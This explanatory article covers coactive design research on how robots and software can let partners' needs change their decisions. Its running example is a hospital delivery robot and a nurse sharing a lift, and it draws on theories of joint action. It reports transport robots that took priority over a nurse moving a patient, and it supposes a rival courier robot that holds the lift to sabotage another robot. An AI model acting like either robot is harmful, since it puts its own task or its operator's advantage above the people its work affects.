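# Consideration for interdependence: how autonomous systems can let a partner's needs change their decisions

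## Joint activity and the ways partners depend on each other

Consideration for interdependence is a requirement some researchers place on robots and software that work alongside people. It means that the needs of the people who rely on such a machine should be able to change what it decides to do. The phrase comes from *Coactive Design*, a 2010 paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, a group based mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Delft University of Technology. The paper also lists two companion requirements, awareness of interdependence and the capability to support it. In the group's usage, an agent is any artificial actor, whether a robot or a program, and its partners are the other participants in the work, usually people. Using the word "partner" this way does not imply that a machine can be a teammate in any fuller sense, which researchers still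 dispute. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) records the objection that talk of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems.

Early robotics researchers mostly imagined machines that would replace people, so they had little reason to think about how the two would work together. Designers broke a job into tasks and gave each task to a person or a machine. Later systems could reassign tasks while the work was going on, but dividing up tasks remained the main idea. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a longer paper under the same title, object that this approach leaves out the work that people and machines have to do together.

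### The solo and the duet

The idea of joint activity comes from the study of language. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) argued that a conversation is a joint action, meaning one that a group of people carries out by acting in coordination with each other. In his best-known example, Clark plays a Mozart sonata alone and decides for himself when to begin, how fast to go and when to play loudly. When he plays a Mozart duet with his friend Michael, each player's actions depend on the other's, and they have to make those decisions together.

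Clark then imagines playing his part of the duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once with Michael, while someone listens through earphones to his part only. The listener might notice no difference, but Clark's actions would be very different, because in the second performance he would coordinate every one of them with Michael. He calls the individual acts in the solo "autonomous actions" and those in the duet "participatory actions." Participants need not do similar things, as when a driver coordinates with a pedestrian who is trying to cross the road, or a ballerina with an orchestra.

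Johnson and his co-authors applied Clark's idea of joint activity to machines. In this sense, joint activity is activity in which what one party does depends on what another does, and usually the reverse, over a sustained series of actions. Some current writers use a looser definition. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) requires only that more than one agent, human or machine, contribute to completing a task. That would include two robots that clean opposite ends of a building and never affect each other. The narrower definition is the useful one here, because without dependence an agent has nothing to consider.

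### A robot, a nurse and one lift

In a hospital, for example, a delivery robot takes medicines and supplies from the basement to the wards. A nurse on one of those wards looks after patients and sometimes has to move them between floors. The nurse needs what the robot brings, and the robot needs somebody on the ward to unload it. They share one lift, and occasionally both need it at the same time.

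The robot can let her take the lift first, tell her that it is late, or carry something for her on its way, such as a blood sample that she would otherwise take down to the laboratory herself.

St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, brought in a fleet of transport robots in 2006, and their makers first set them up to override everyone else who was using a lift. *An automated box on wheels* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2021) reports that a nurse there was riding with a patient in recovery when a robot claimed the lift. She and the patient had to get out in the basement and wait until the robot had finished. Her account comes from interviews for Søraa and Fostervold's *The secret lives of Automated Guided Vehicles (AGVs) at a Norwegian hospital* (2021), which is mainly about how people come to see such machines as social. It is one person's story and doesn't show how often this happened. Danbury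 Hospital in Connecticut has also given robots priority, and a photograph reproduced in Siwek and Świetlicka's *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) shows its service lifts under a sign that reads "Robot Has Priority".

### Two senses of autonomy

The robot in Trondheim found its way, called the lift and continued its delivery without help. It did well by the usual measure of a robot, which is autonomy. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish two everyday senses of that word.

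Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine can operate without outside help. A Roomba is self-sufficient at vacuuming a room because it can do so on its own. Self-directedness is how free a machine is from outside control. The Mars Rover had little self-directedness because NASA engineers controlled it tightly.

A machine can be fully autonomous in the first sense and not autonomous at all in the second. Johnson and his co-authors describe a computer that can find the options, select one, start the action and report the result, but depends on a person's request or approval at every step. Both kinds of autonomy also depend on the task. A car that can drive a set course by itself may be unable to go to the shop and fetch the groceries.

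Engineers have long graded machines on a single scale of autonomy. The classic version, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for underwater robots, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. This kind of scale ranks a machine by how little it needs the person and leaves out what the person needs from the machine.

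In their 2010 paper, Johnson and colleagues therefore add support for interdependence as a third axis, perpendicular to the other two. They split it into two parts: how well an agent supports partners who depend on it, and how well it deals with its own dependence on them. The lift robot shows why this axis is needed. It could use the lift without help or permission, so it scored high on both older axes, yet the nurse still ended up in the basement. A designer could make the robot less self-directed by having it ask a member of staff before every ride. That might have spared her the wait, but someone would have to respond to each request, and the robot would be no better at accommodating her.

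Agents still need some autonomy. An agent that can do very little by itself is a burden on its team, and the 2010 paper treats some independence as a precondition for interdependence.

### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Writers on teamwork often use "dependence" and "interdependence" as synonyms, or treat interdependence as mutual dependence. The 2014 paper distinguishes the two, starting with the concept of capacity. Capacity is the full set of inherent knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that an entity needs to perform an activity competently by itself. For a robot that fetches a can of soda, capacity includes planning a path to the refrigerator, identifying the right can and having enough battery for the trip. It also includes enough speed if someone wants the soda within half a minute.

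An entity is dependent when it lacks a capacity it needs to perform an activity competently in a given context, and independent when it has that capacity. By this definition, dependence involves only the entity and its situation. A robot with no arm is dependent when it needs to open a closed door, even if nobody else is in the building.

Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage the dependencies in their joint activity, whether those dependencies are required or only offer an opportunity. Each relationship has a reason, often a missing capacity, and a remedy, which is whatever the designer provides to deal with it.

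A remedy for one dependency can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who depends on a guide dog for navigation. The person then needs a way to control where the dog leads, which they would not need without the dog. This new dependency may also call for a remedy.

Delivery robots cause the same cascade. A hospital that buys robots to move supplies because it is short of porters then needs people to load them, receive what they bring, clean them and rescue them when they fail. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated this with transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg, assigning the support work to the same porters the robots were supposed to relieve. In their earlier set of runs, adding two robots made slightly more deliveries late and left the porters with less free time in stretches long enough to use. The result may not carry over to a real hospital, because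 Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume the staffing levels and deadlines, but it shows that a robot can complete its own trips while the people around it fall further behind.

The word "complementary" in the definition also matters, because partners with a shared purpose rely on each other. A cargo car needs an engine to move, and the engine needs the car to hold the cargo, since the two are there to move cargo from one place to another. Without that purpose, the engine could leave without the car. Two strangers who want the same lift are only in each other's way, whereas the robot and the nurse are interdependent because the delivery and the care of the patients are part of the same work.

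### Kinds of dependency

In 1967 the organisational theorist James Thompson distinguished three types of interdependence between the units of an organisation, and his classification is the oldest still in wide use. In pooled interdependence, each unit contributes separately to the whole and draws support from it, as when two wards share a hospital's budget. In sequential interdependence, one unit needs another's output, as when a ward cannot give a medicine until the pharmacy has prepared it. In reciprocal interdependence, each unit needs the other's output, as when a ward sends samples to the laboratory and the results determine which samples it sends next. Researchers still classify human-AI teams this way. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) finds a cluster of studies in which one person and one AI system depend on each other reciprocally and cannot swap roles.

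Thompson's types describe how one unit's output affects another, which is too coarse for designing an agent. The 2010 paper examines the individual dependencies that make up such relationships. It starts from the work of Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, who defined coordination as managing interdependencies between activities. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) restates three of their classes: prerequisites, where one activity produces what another consumes; shared resources; and simultaneity, where two activities must happen at related times. Johnson and his co-authors believe that two basic kinds of dependency are enough to build all of these.

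An activity has a resource dependency when it needs a tool, a space, the product of another process or someone's ability to perform an action. For example, a nurse who has to move a bed needs the lift.

A temporal dependency is a relation in time between activities. In the 2010 paper, A₀ is the moment activity A starts and Aₙ is the moment it ends. "A must start after B is complete" is then the constraint that Bₙ comes before A₀. Other constraints make two activities start together, end together or overlap.

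Resource and temporal dependencies combine to form the more familiar patterns. Suppose a robot delivers a medicine that a nurse needs for a round. The round has a resource dependency on the medicine and a temporal dependency on the delivery, which must end before the round starts. Together, these dependencies make the delivery a prerequisite in Malone and Crowston's sense.

Either kind brings a monitoring dependency with it. Whoever waits for something has to find out when it is available, either by watching or by waiting for a signal. In the paper's example, an agent that needs a lift can watch the doors or rely on a bell or an arrow that lights up. The party that others are watching may also have to make its state visible. If the robot gives no sign of where it is, the nurse can only keep looking down the corridor.

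Any of these dependencies can be hard or soft. A dependency is hard if the activity cannot proceed without the thing it depends on, and soft if the activity can proceed but may go better with it. A robot that must enter a room with one door has a hard dependency on that door. If the room has a second door, the robot's dependency on each door is soft. The same lift can be a hard dependency for a nurse moving a patient in a bed and a soft one for a nurse on her own who can use the staircase next to it.

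Soft dependencies also include information and small favours that nobody strictly requires. The 2010 paper mentions a colleague saying she is running late, a warning to watch one's step, and an offer to pick up a prescription on the way past the drugstore. The terms do not quite fit together, because the 2014 paper defines dependence as the lack of a required capacity but says that soft interdependence does not stem from any such lack. A nurse who could take the blood sample down herself is not dependent on the robot in the strict sense, though she would be better off if it took the sample. The easiest fix is to use "dependence" only for the missing capacity and "dependency" for both cases.

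The 2014 paper claims that soft interdependencies often separate great teams from good ones, but offers this as an observation, without measurements. The 2010 paper reports a small pilot study in which twelve people, in all-human teams of various sizes, searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in. The task required just two actions, finding a block and delivering it, yet roughly 60 per cent of what the players said to each other was about where blocks were and how the work was progressing. That share grew as the required order became more complicated. Johnson and colleagues call the results too early to be conclusive, and a count of messages doesn't show how much worse the teams would have done without talking.

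A hard dependency is usually easy for a designer to notice, because the work stops until it is met. A patient's bed, for example, cannot reach the next floor until the lift is free. Soft dependencies are easy to miss, and the list of them has no natural end. Besides reporting a delay or taking a sample, the robot could tell the nurse that the lift is slow today, that the pharmacy is about to close or that a colleague is looking for her, but a robot that did all of this would soon be a nuisance.

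## What consideration is and how it differs from awareness

The robot could store a complete list of the nurse's dependencies and still take the lift every time the doors opened. Johnson and colleagues therefore require more of an agent than knowing who depends on whom. Their 2010 paper takes its requirements from a dictionary.

The entry for "coactive" gives three meanings: joint action; "an impelling or restraining force; a compulsion"; and, in ecology, the reciprocal actions or effects, such as symbiosis, that occur in a community. Johnson and colleagues translate these into three minimum requirements for an agent in joint activity: awareness of interdependence, consideration for it, and the capability to support it. They don't say which meaning goes with which requirement, but if both lists run in the same order, consideration goes with the impelling or restraining force. That fits their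 later discussion of consideration, in which a partner's need can lead an agent to take some actions and keep it from taking others.

### The two paragraphs of 2010

Awareness and capability are the easier requirements to define. An aware agent must know about the interdependence in an activity, but it need not understand the whole activity. Johnson and colleagues illustrate a lack of awareness with flight automation, which shares responsibility for an aircraft with the pilots but has no information about them. Capability means being able to assist a partner and to accept assistance, and both parties need it. For example, a person can help a robot find its way only if the robot's navigation software accepts outside guidance.

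In their two paragraphs on consideration, Johnson and colleagues first argue that awareness helps only if designers build the requirements of interdependence into the agent. They add that most robots were designed to work as independently as possible, so moving from Clark's solo to his duet would be a drastic change.

They point out that joint activity is more constraining than working alone. It may bring collective obligations, duties that fall on the whole team and can apply even to a member who has no assigned task at that moment. These obligations sometimes compel a member to help and sometimes prevent a member from "hogging more than our share of limited resources". The robot can meet them through impelled help, such as carrying the nurse's blood sample to the laboratory because she needs it there, although its own delivery doesn't require the detour. It can also meet them through restraint,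 such as leaving the lift to her because she needs it.

In neither paragraph do Johnson and colleagues make clear whether the engineer or the agent does the considering. They write about taking interdependence into account "in the design of an agent's autonomous capabilities", which is an engineer's job. When they discuss capability, though, they describe consideration as "deliberative or cognitive processes", which sounds like something the agent does while it works. These are different, because an engineer could think hard about nurses and still build a robot that never takes any information about them into account.

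The rest of the paper is about awareness, so it doesn't resolve this. The third axis it adds to autonomy doesn't help either, because it measures only capability. An agent could score high on it and never use that capability for anyone's benefit.

The group's later publications emphasise other ideas. *The fundamental principle of coactive design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) is a revised version of the paper. Its abstract focuses on how an understanding of interdependence should shape engineers' design of agent architectures and capabilities, and does not mention consideration. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a magazine article by Johnson and colleagues from the same year, repeats that participants in joint activity give up some individual autonomy for the sake of the group's goals, but leaves out the list of three requirements. By 2014 Johnson and colleagues were stating their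 requirements as observability, predictability and directability, which concern what partners can see, foresee and influence.

### Changing only the dependence

A usable definition of consideration has to let someone check whether an agent meets it. Suppose an agent shows consideration when a partner's dependence can change its decision in the partner's or the team's favour. An experimenter could then test for consideration by keeping the agent's own task fixed, changing only the partner's dependence, and seeing whether the agent chooses differently.

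In the hospital, a tester could run the same delivery twice. Both times, the robot stands in front of an empty lift in the basement with the same load and deadline, and the nurse stands by the lift doors three floors up with a patient in a bed. In the first run, she has to take the patient down for a scan, and the hospital's list of transport requests shows this to the robot. In the second, she has only stopped to adjust a drip, and the list shows no request. If the robot sends the lift up to her in the first run and rides in it in the second, her need changed its decision.

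To keep the robot's task fixed, the tester has to make sure that each action affects the delivery in the same way in both runs. If the nurse were already in the lift with the bed, the robot might stay out because it would not fit. If she were the person who unloads the robot, it might let her go first so that she would be back in time to unload it. A machine that attended only to its own delivery would do the same, so the tester could have someone else unload the robot.

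The condition can be written as a property of the agent's policy, which is the rule that takes it from a situation to an action. Let x stand for everything in the situation except the nurse's need, and let d be 1 if she needs the lift and 0 if she does not. The policy π then gives the action π(x, 1) when she needs it and π(x, 0) when she doesn't. Let V(a; x, d) be the expected value of an action a to the partner or the team. The agent shows consideration in situation x if

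V(π(x, 1); x, 1) > V(π(x, 0); x, 1).

Both sides of the inequality measure value when the nurse needs the lift. The left side is the value of what the robot does, and the right side is the value of what it would have done if she had not needed the lift. The two sides can differ only if the actions differ, so the inequality holds only if her need changes the robot's choice and the change is for the better.

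Suppose the robot normally rides at once, which would keep the nurse and her patient waiting for six minutes. When she needs the lift, it waits, and its delivery arrives two minutes late. If the team counts every minute of delay as a loss of one, it loses 2 when the robot waits and would lose 6 if it rode, so the robot passes. Now suppose the delivery is so urgent that each minute of its delay counts as ten. The team then loses 20 when the robot waits. The nurse is still better off, but the team is worse off. The robot passes if V measures her benefit and fails if it measures the team's, so the tester has to decide beforehand which one to use.

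V is an expected value, so the robot does not fail the test just because the radiology department cancels the scan a minute later. If the robot's choices vary from run to run, the tester can compare averages over many runs.

If the robot takes the lift before the nurse once, that is weak evidence that it lacks consideration, because its delivery may have been more urgent and a considerate person would sometimes go first too. The tester should therefore try many situations, varying how serious the nurse's need is and how urgent the robot's delivery is. The nurse's need has some influence on the robot's choice if the robot gives way for a bleeding patient but not for a routine scan, and no influence if it goes first however badly she needs the lift.

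A robot may also fail because it has no information about the nurse or no way to help her. The tester can find out which by checking the three requirements separately, as in the table below.

| Requirement | What the tester does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Changes whether the nurse needs the lift and reads the robot's records | The records change with her need |
| Consideration | Changes her need again, after checking that the robot has the information and is able to wait | The robot's choice changes to her benefit or the team's |
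| Capability | Orders the robot to wait | The robot waits and the nurse gets the lift |

A robot that passes the consideration test must have had some information about the nurse's need and some way of acting on it, so it meets all three requirements, at least in that situation. But a robot can be aware and capable and still not take her need into account.

### Four cases

Suppose the robot reports that a nurse is waiting upstairs with a patient and then takes the lift anyway. It sends the report only when she is waiting, so it is aware of her need, and it would have waited if ordered to. But its choice about the lift is the same whether or not she needs it, so that choice shows no consideration. The report is a separate action, which counts as a small piece of impelled help if it reaches a colleague who can look after her other patients in the meantime, but helps nobody if it only goes into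 a log file. A tester therefore has to specify which of the robot's decisions the test covers.

A manufacturer might instead build a robot that pauses for thirty seconds in front of every lift so that anyone who needs the lift can go first. This robot cannot detect people. It pauses for just as long when the corridor is empty or when it is carrying something urgent. Since the nurse's need never changes what the robot does, it fails the test. She may still get the lift because of the pause, which exists because somebody thought about people like her.

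The two readings of the 2010 paper give different answers here. We can apply the same test to the manufacturer by asking whether it would have built in the pause for a hospital where robots have their own lift. If not, the staff's dependence changed the design in their favour. It is clearer to call this considerate design and keep "consideration" for agents whose own choices change. Considerate design is still useful, because a fixed pause is easy for staff to predict and does not depend on a working sensor. However, it covers only the needs its designer foresaw. The transport robots in Trondheim also came with a fixed rule, but it gave the robots priority over everyone else.

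Many real robots would fall between using a fixed pause and having full information about the nurse. A robot that gives way to every bed it detects will usually give way to people who need the lift, but it would fail the comparison above, in which the nurse has a bed both times. It could improve by asking her where she is going, if the answer is worth the interruption. One line of code that checks the list of transport requests could also be enough to pass. That is less than the phrase "deliberative or cognitive processes" suggests, but the nurse gets the lift either way, and a tester can observe a changed choice much more easily than deliberation.

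Another robot might give weight to the nurse's needs but have no way to help. Suppose she has a blood sample to send to the laboratory, and the robot is on its way there with a locked compartment that only the basement staff can open. It drives past her, just as a robot that gave her needs no weight would. To tell which kind of robot it is, the tester can fit it with an open tray, add the tray to the options its software considers, and run the comparison again. If the robot now stops when she has a sample to send and drives past when she doesn't, it previously lacked only a way to carry the sample.

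The ward may also lack a capability. If nobody there can hand the sample over, the robot's tray makes no difference. As Johnson and colleagues put it, "one can only give if the others can take". It is probably rare for a robot to be completely unable to help, since one with no tray might still be able to tell the nurse when the next porter is coming.

Finally, an agent may respond to another party's dependence in order to exploit it. Suppose a competing courier company also runs a robot in the hospital and has programmed it to make the hospital's own robot look slow. Between deliveries, the rival robot holds the lift on the top floor whenever the hospital's robot needs it, and releases it otherwise. Its own deliveries take the same time either way. The rival is aware of the dependence, can act on it, and changes its choice in response, so a test based only on whether its choice changes would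 count it as considerate. The inequality above rules it out, because the hospital's robot would be better off if the rival released the lift, as it does when there is no dependence to exploit.

### Heedful interrelating

Organisational researchers had described something close to consideration among people long before 2010. Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, wanted to explain how organisations perform when they need almost continuous reliability. Their example was flight operations on aircraft carriers, where a small error can lead to catastrophe. They described three parts of what they called heedful interrelating. People contribute their own actions, represent to themselves the system of connected actions to which their own belong, and subordinate their contributions to that system by shaping them to help the others and fit what the joint action seems to require.

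The three parts roughly match the requirements of coactive design. Representing is a form of awareness, and subordinating is close to consideration, because the needs of the joint action shape what each person does. Contributing matches capability less closely, because contributing refers to what people actually do, while capability refers to what they could do.

The idea of heed comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *Operationalizing Heedful Interrelating* (Stephens and Lyddy, 2016) explains it as attending to how one does something while doing it, as when someone drives carefully or a clown trips artfully to get a laugh. Ryle insisted that a person who thinks about what they are doing is doing one thing, not two. If Ryle is right, the phrase "deliberative or cognitive processes" doesn't have to mean a separate stage of reasoning before the action. Consideration can lie in how the agent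 carries out the action, as when a robot slows down while passing a nurse who is giving an injection.

Heed also comes in degrees. *Collective Mind in Organizations* contrasts it with performance that is "careless, unmindful, thoughtless, unconcerned, and indifferent". Weick and Roberts argue that errors decrease as heedful interrelating increases. The collective mind they describe is a pattern across a whole group, whereas the changed-dependence test examines one agent at a time. A ward could work heedfully because its nurses have learned to keep out of the robots' way, even if the robots don't take the nurses into account.

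Stephens and Lyddy found that earlier studies tended not to distinguish the three parts of heedful interrelating. Some researchers, for example, asked team members whether they had carefully interrelated their actions, which could refer to any of the three. To measure the parts separately, Stephens and Lyddy asked 50 newly formed teams of three undergraduates to compose a song together in a laboratory. They measured contributing by judging, from short video clips, how each member divided attention between their own actions and those of others. They measured subordinating by responsive communication, and representing by the feeling that the team was acting as a whole.

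Teams whose members spread their attention more widely and communicated more responsively had a stronger feeling of acting as a whole, and responsive communication also predicted how well a team performed. Stephens and Lyddy measured how responsive people were rather than assigning some teams to be more responsive, so part of the link may have another cause, such as musical experience. Their measure also differs from the changed-dependence test because they looked at whether people responded to each other in a relevant and timely way, and someone can answer a teammate promptly without changing their own plans.

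### The objection that machines are not teammates

Weick and Roberts were writing about people, and some researchers think that designers should not apply ideas about human teams to machines at all. Ben Shneiderman (2021) makes this case in *Human-Centered AI*. He argues that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants in work, and that people remain accountable for what computers do. He also believes that thinking of machines as teammates makes them worse, because designers imitate human abilities and neglect what computers do best. In one of his examples, designers had a rescue robot describe what its camera saw in text messages, although a photograph would have given the operators more detail faster.

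Shneiderman prefers the term "tele-bots" for devices that people control. One of his examples is the da Vinci surgical system, which a surgeon controls from a console. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of frameworks for collaboration between people and AI, summarises the choice he sees between teammates and "supertools". In his view, teammates imply shared goals and distributed agency, and make it unclear who is responsible, while supertools imply human control and predictable results.

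His argument is partly about expectations. Shneiderman quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who concluded in 2007 that "robots fail as teammates". They argued that calling a robot a teammate suggests it can fill a human role, and that people react badly when it can't. A robot also lacks a human-like mental model of the work and a sense of self, which gives human teams further reason to distrust and reject it. Shneiderman even finds support in a 2004 list of ten challenges for making machines team players, by Gary Klein and colleagues including Bradshaw and Feltovich of the coactive design group. They offered the list partly as a warning that technology can disrupt coordination as well as support it.

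*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested the claim that people readily form team relationships with computers by telling some of its 56 participants that they were interdependent with a computer. This kind of experiment changes what people believe about a machine, but it can't show whether the machine takes their needs into account, which the changed-dependence test is meant to show.

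Present-day definitions of human-AI teaming also rely on people's beliefs. They require people to perceive the AI as a teammate, which is supposed to distinguish a team from a person with a tool. Yet *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* finds it unclear what makes the AI in many experimental teams more than a tool. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments in which researchers applied the label "teammate" to very different arrangements. Nearly half of this literature examines something closer to an assistant, with one person and one AI system working in sequence and the person always starting the action. A designer can therefore learn very little from the label about whether a system's choices depend on what its partner needs.

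The reply to the objection is that a machine can pass the changed-dependence test without feeling concern, because the test is about behaviour. What matters is whether the nurse's need changes the robot's choice for the better, not whether the robot has an inner life. Even a pedestrian crossing with a push button can pass, since it stops the traffic when someone needs to cross, and nobody would call it a teammate. Consideration in this sense is a modest property that a well-designed tool can have. Shneiderman allows for devices that combine human control with proven features from teammate designs, and giving way at a lift could be one such feature.

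Others have tried to avoid the choice between tool and teammate. Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and suggest thinking of the machine as a sidekick. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) keeps the word "teammate" but compares military AI systems to the dogs that soldiers handle. It argues that people should pursue goals together with these systems, but that the systems are not yet agents in the philosophical sense. It also warns handlers not to give the systems undue moral weight.

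This reply doesn't answer the whole objection. If a robot that passes the test gives way at the wrong moment and a medicine arrives late, the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible, because the robot can't be. The word "consideration" may also raise the expectations that Groom and Nass warned about. A nurse who has seen the robot give way ten times may rely on it to do so again in a situation its software does not recognise.

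A designer who followed Shneiderman might prefer to give the nurse a button that reserves the lift, so that she makes the decision and the robot doesn't have to guess what she needs. But pressing the button also informs the robot that she needs the lift, and if it then waits, her dependence has changed its choice. The two designs differ mainly in whether the robot may ever refuse her, for example because it is carrying blood for an operation, and in what happens when she can't reach the button because she has both hands on the bed.

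## Why taking part in a shared activity obliges an agent to hold back or help

Johnson and colleagues wrote that joint activity can bring collective obligations, but they did not explain where those obligations come from. When a nurse and a robot both need the lift, it isn't obvious why working in the same hospital should give the robot a reason to wait. By the time Johnson and colleagues wrote, philosophers and computer scientists had been working on the question for about twenty years, using examples such as duets, convoys and a dinner for two. They disagree about whether the reason to help comes from the participants' intentions or from an agreement between them.

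### Singers who would not help each other

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential answer in "Shared Cooperative Activity" (1992). According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman thinks such activity requires mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

Participants are mutually responsive when each adjusts its actions and intentions to changes in the other's. A robot that plans a new route when it learns that the nurse's schedule has changed is responsive, but so is the rival courier's robot that occupies the lift whenever the hospital's robot needs it. Responsiveness alone therefore doesn't give an agent a reason to help.

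Commitment to the joint activity means that each participant intends that they do it together, through plans that mesh. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, their plans don't mesh. The same is true if the robot and the nurse both need the lift at ten o'clock, and one plan will have to change. Hoffman, a robotics researcher, adds that participants have to keep adjusting their plans so that they still mesh when circumstances change.

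Bratman shows why he needs the third feature with an example of two unhelpful singers. Each intends that they sing a duet and fits their own notes to what they hear from the other. Each expects the other to sing every note correctly, and neither would help if the other stumbled. Both happen to sing well, so the duet goes perfectly. Bratman accepts that they sing it together intentionally, but he denies that this is shared cooperative activity, because they have no commitment to support each other.

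These two are not disposed to help each other, but an audience would notice only if one of them faltered. Similarly, a robot could share a lift with nurses for months without trouble simply because they never needed it at the same time. To find out whether the robot would give way, a tester has to create a situation in which both need the lift at once, as in the changed-dependence test.

Bratman requires only "minimal cooperative stability", which means that each participant is committed to helping in at least some relevant circumstance. Hoffman calls the idea of mutual support fragile because it also covers people who help only in exchange for getting their own plans carried out. Under Bratman's account, the lift robot could not hold to a schedule that the nurse's plans cannot fit around. It would also have to adjust when her plans change and sometimes help her with her part. But a robot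 that gave up the lift only for a bleeding patient might meet Bratman's minimum, and a nurse with a routine scan would still have to wait.

*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out Bratman's later account, in which the participants' intentions also depend on each other to persist, and all of this has to be common knowledge between them. That works as long as each knows what the other still intends.

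### The convoy and the duty to tell

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes a convoy in which one driver leads and the other follows until he knows his way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know that. Two drivers who are simply on the same road often don't know this about each other.

Suppose the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives. A rational agent gives up a goal it believes is impossible, so he may speed away. If the follower recognises a street, he has what he wanted and may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither of these happens and both drivers act "with the utmost of consideration for the other", they can misunderstand each other. The leader makes a turn, and the follower concludes that the leader is lost and makes other plans. Or the follower stops because of car trouble, and the leader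 assumes that the follower now knows the way.

To fix this, Levesque and his co-authors start with one person's commitment. Someone has a persistent goal p if they believe p is false, want it to become true, and keep wanting this until they believe it is true or never will be. They may also stop if q, their reason for wanting p, no longer holds.

This definition cannot be extended to two people simply by replacing belief with mutual belief, which both hold, both believe the other holds, and so on. The extended definition would require the shared goal to last until the pair mutually believe that it is impossible. If the leader alone discovers that it is impossible, he has to drop it before then, so the definition would imply that the two were never jointly committed.

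Levesque and colleagues therefore require only what they call a weak goal. One participant, x, has p as a weak goal relative to another, y, in any of three cases:

- x does not believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

They can then define a joint persistent goal:

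JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL [MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p)

MB stands for mutual belief between x and y, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. MG(p) means x and y mutually believe that both want p to come true, and WMG(p) means they mutually believe that both have p as a weak goal. They start out agreeing that p is not yet true and that both want it. They then keep p at least as a weak goal until they agree that it is true, that it never will be, or that the reason for wanting it no longer holds.

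Under this definition, a participant who privately discovers that the shared goal has been achieved, or has become impossible, must tell the other participants. If the robot finds out that the pharmacy has run out of a medicine, it has to stop trying to deliver it. But the nurse doesn't know yet, so the robot's weak goal continues as a commitment to letting her know. Similarly, the follower who recognises his street has to signal before he turns off. Neither driver may give up merely because he suspects that the other has given up.

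Two agents have a joint intention when they have a joint persistent goal of doing something together while mutually believing that they are doing it. Each wants the whole action done, so neither will deliberately make the other's part impossible. If one sees the other struggling, it will want to redo its own part to get the whole action right. This gives each a reason to help, but either may refuse to do its part once the other's has become impossible.

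Suppose a robot and a nurse have a joint intention to get a medicine to a patient. The robot must not leave with the medicine just because nobody came to meet it, or do anything it believes would prevent the nurse from giving the medicine to the patient. It must tell her when it has left the medicine on the ward or cannot bring it, and should come back if the handover fails.

None of this gets her the lift, because her other patient's scan is not part of the goal they share. Even if it were, the definition requires only that the goal be achieved eventually, and a six-minute wait would not prevent that. A designer would have to write the deadline into the goal, for example "the patient reaches the scanner by ten".

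Telling people also takes effort, as does working on a goal that a partner may already have given up. In the abstract of *Teamwork* (1991), Cohen and Levesque argue that agents accept this effort because it lets them share the work despite certain failures and misunderstandings. The 1990 paper compares the alternative, in which each participant quits as soon as there is any doubt, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the project collapses and both are worse off.

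Levesque and his co-authors simplify by assuming that the participants can always reach the right mutual belief, which fails when a robot has no radio signal in a lift shaft. They suggest that q could include an expiry date. A hospital might then decide that an unconfirmed delivery lapses after a set time and a porter checks on it.

### Intending that someone else succeeds

The convoy drivers are committed to one outcome. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) describes in more detail how each participant should regard the other's work. Its model, SharedPlans, is a specification for designing agents that collaborate with people or with each other. In its main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together.

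Kate intends to make the appetizer. An intention to do something commits her to working out how to do it and eventually to acting, and it can only be about her own actions. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. An intention that something be the case doesn't directly require her to plan how to bring it about, but it affects her choices in two ways.

It rules out conflicting actions. Suppose they own one lasagna pan, and Kate thinks of making spinach squares, which need the same pan at the same time. Grosz and Kraus have an axiom for this:

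Bel(G, CONF(α, β)) ⇒ [Int.Tx(G, α) ⇒ ¬Int.Ty(G, β)]

If an agent G believes that α and β conflict, it cannot intend both. This applies whether each intention is an intention to act or an intention that something hold. For example, if Kate intends that Dan succeed with the lasagna and believes that making spinach squares would conflict with this, she cannot also intend to make them, so she may make mushroom puffs instead.

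When Kate and Dan make dinner together, Kate's intention that Dan succeed may lead her to form new intentions to help him or stay out of his way. If his egg whites won't stiffen, she can discuss the problem with him. While he whips cream for the dessert, she can leave the mixer free and avoid asking him to plant the vegetable garden. Otherwise she doesn't have to think about how to chop nuts or whip cream, so they don't plan the whole dinner twice.

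In this model, a robot that intends that the nurse be able to take her patient down at ten cannot also intend to ride the lift at ten if it believes the two conflict. Unlike a joint persistent goal alone, this intention specifies a time. The robot should also avoid calling her to unload it while she is moving the patient, just as Kate avoids giving Dan extra work. If she runs into trouble, it should consider how it could help, such as by telling the scanning room that she will be late.

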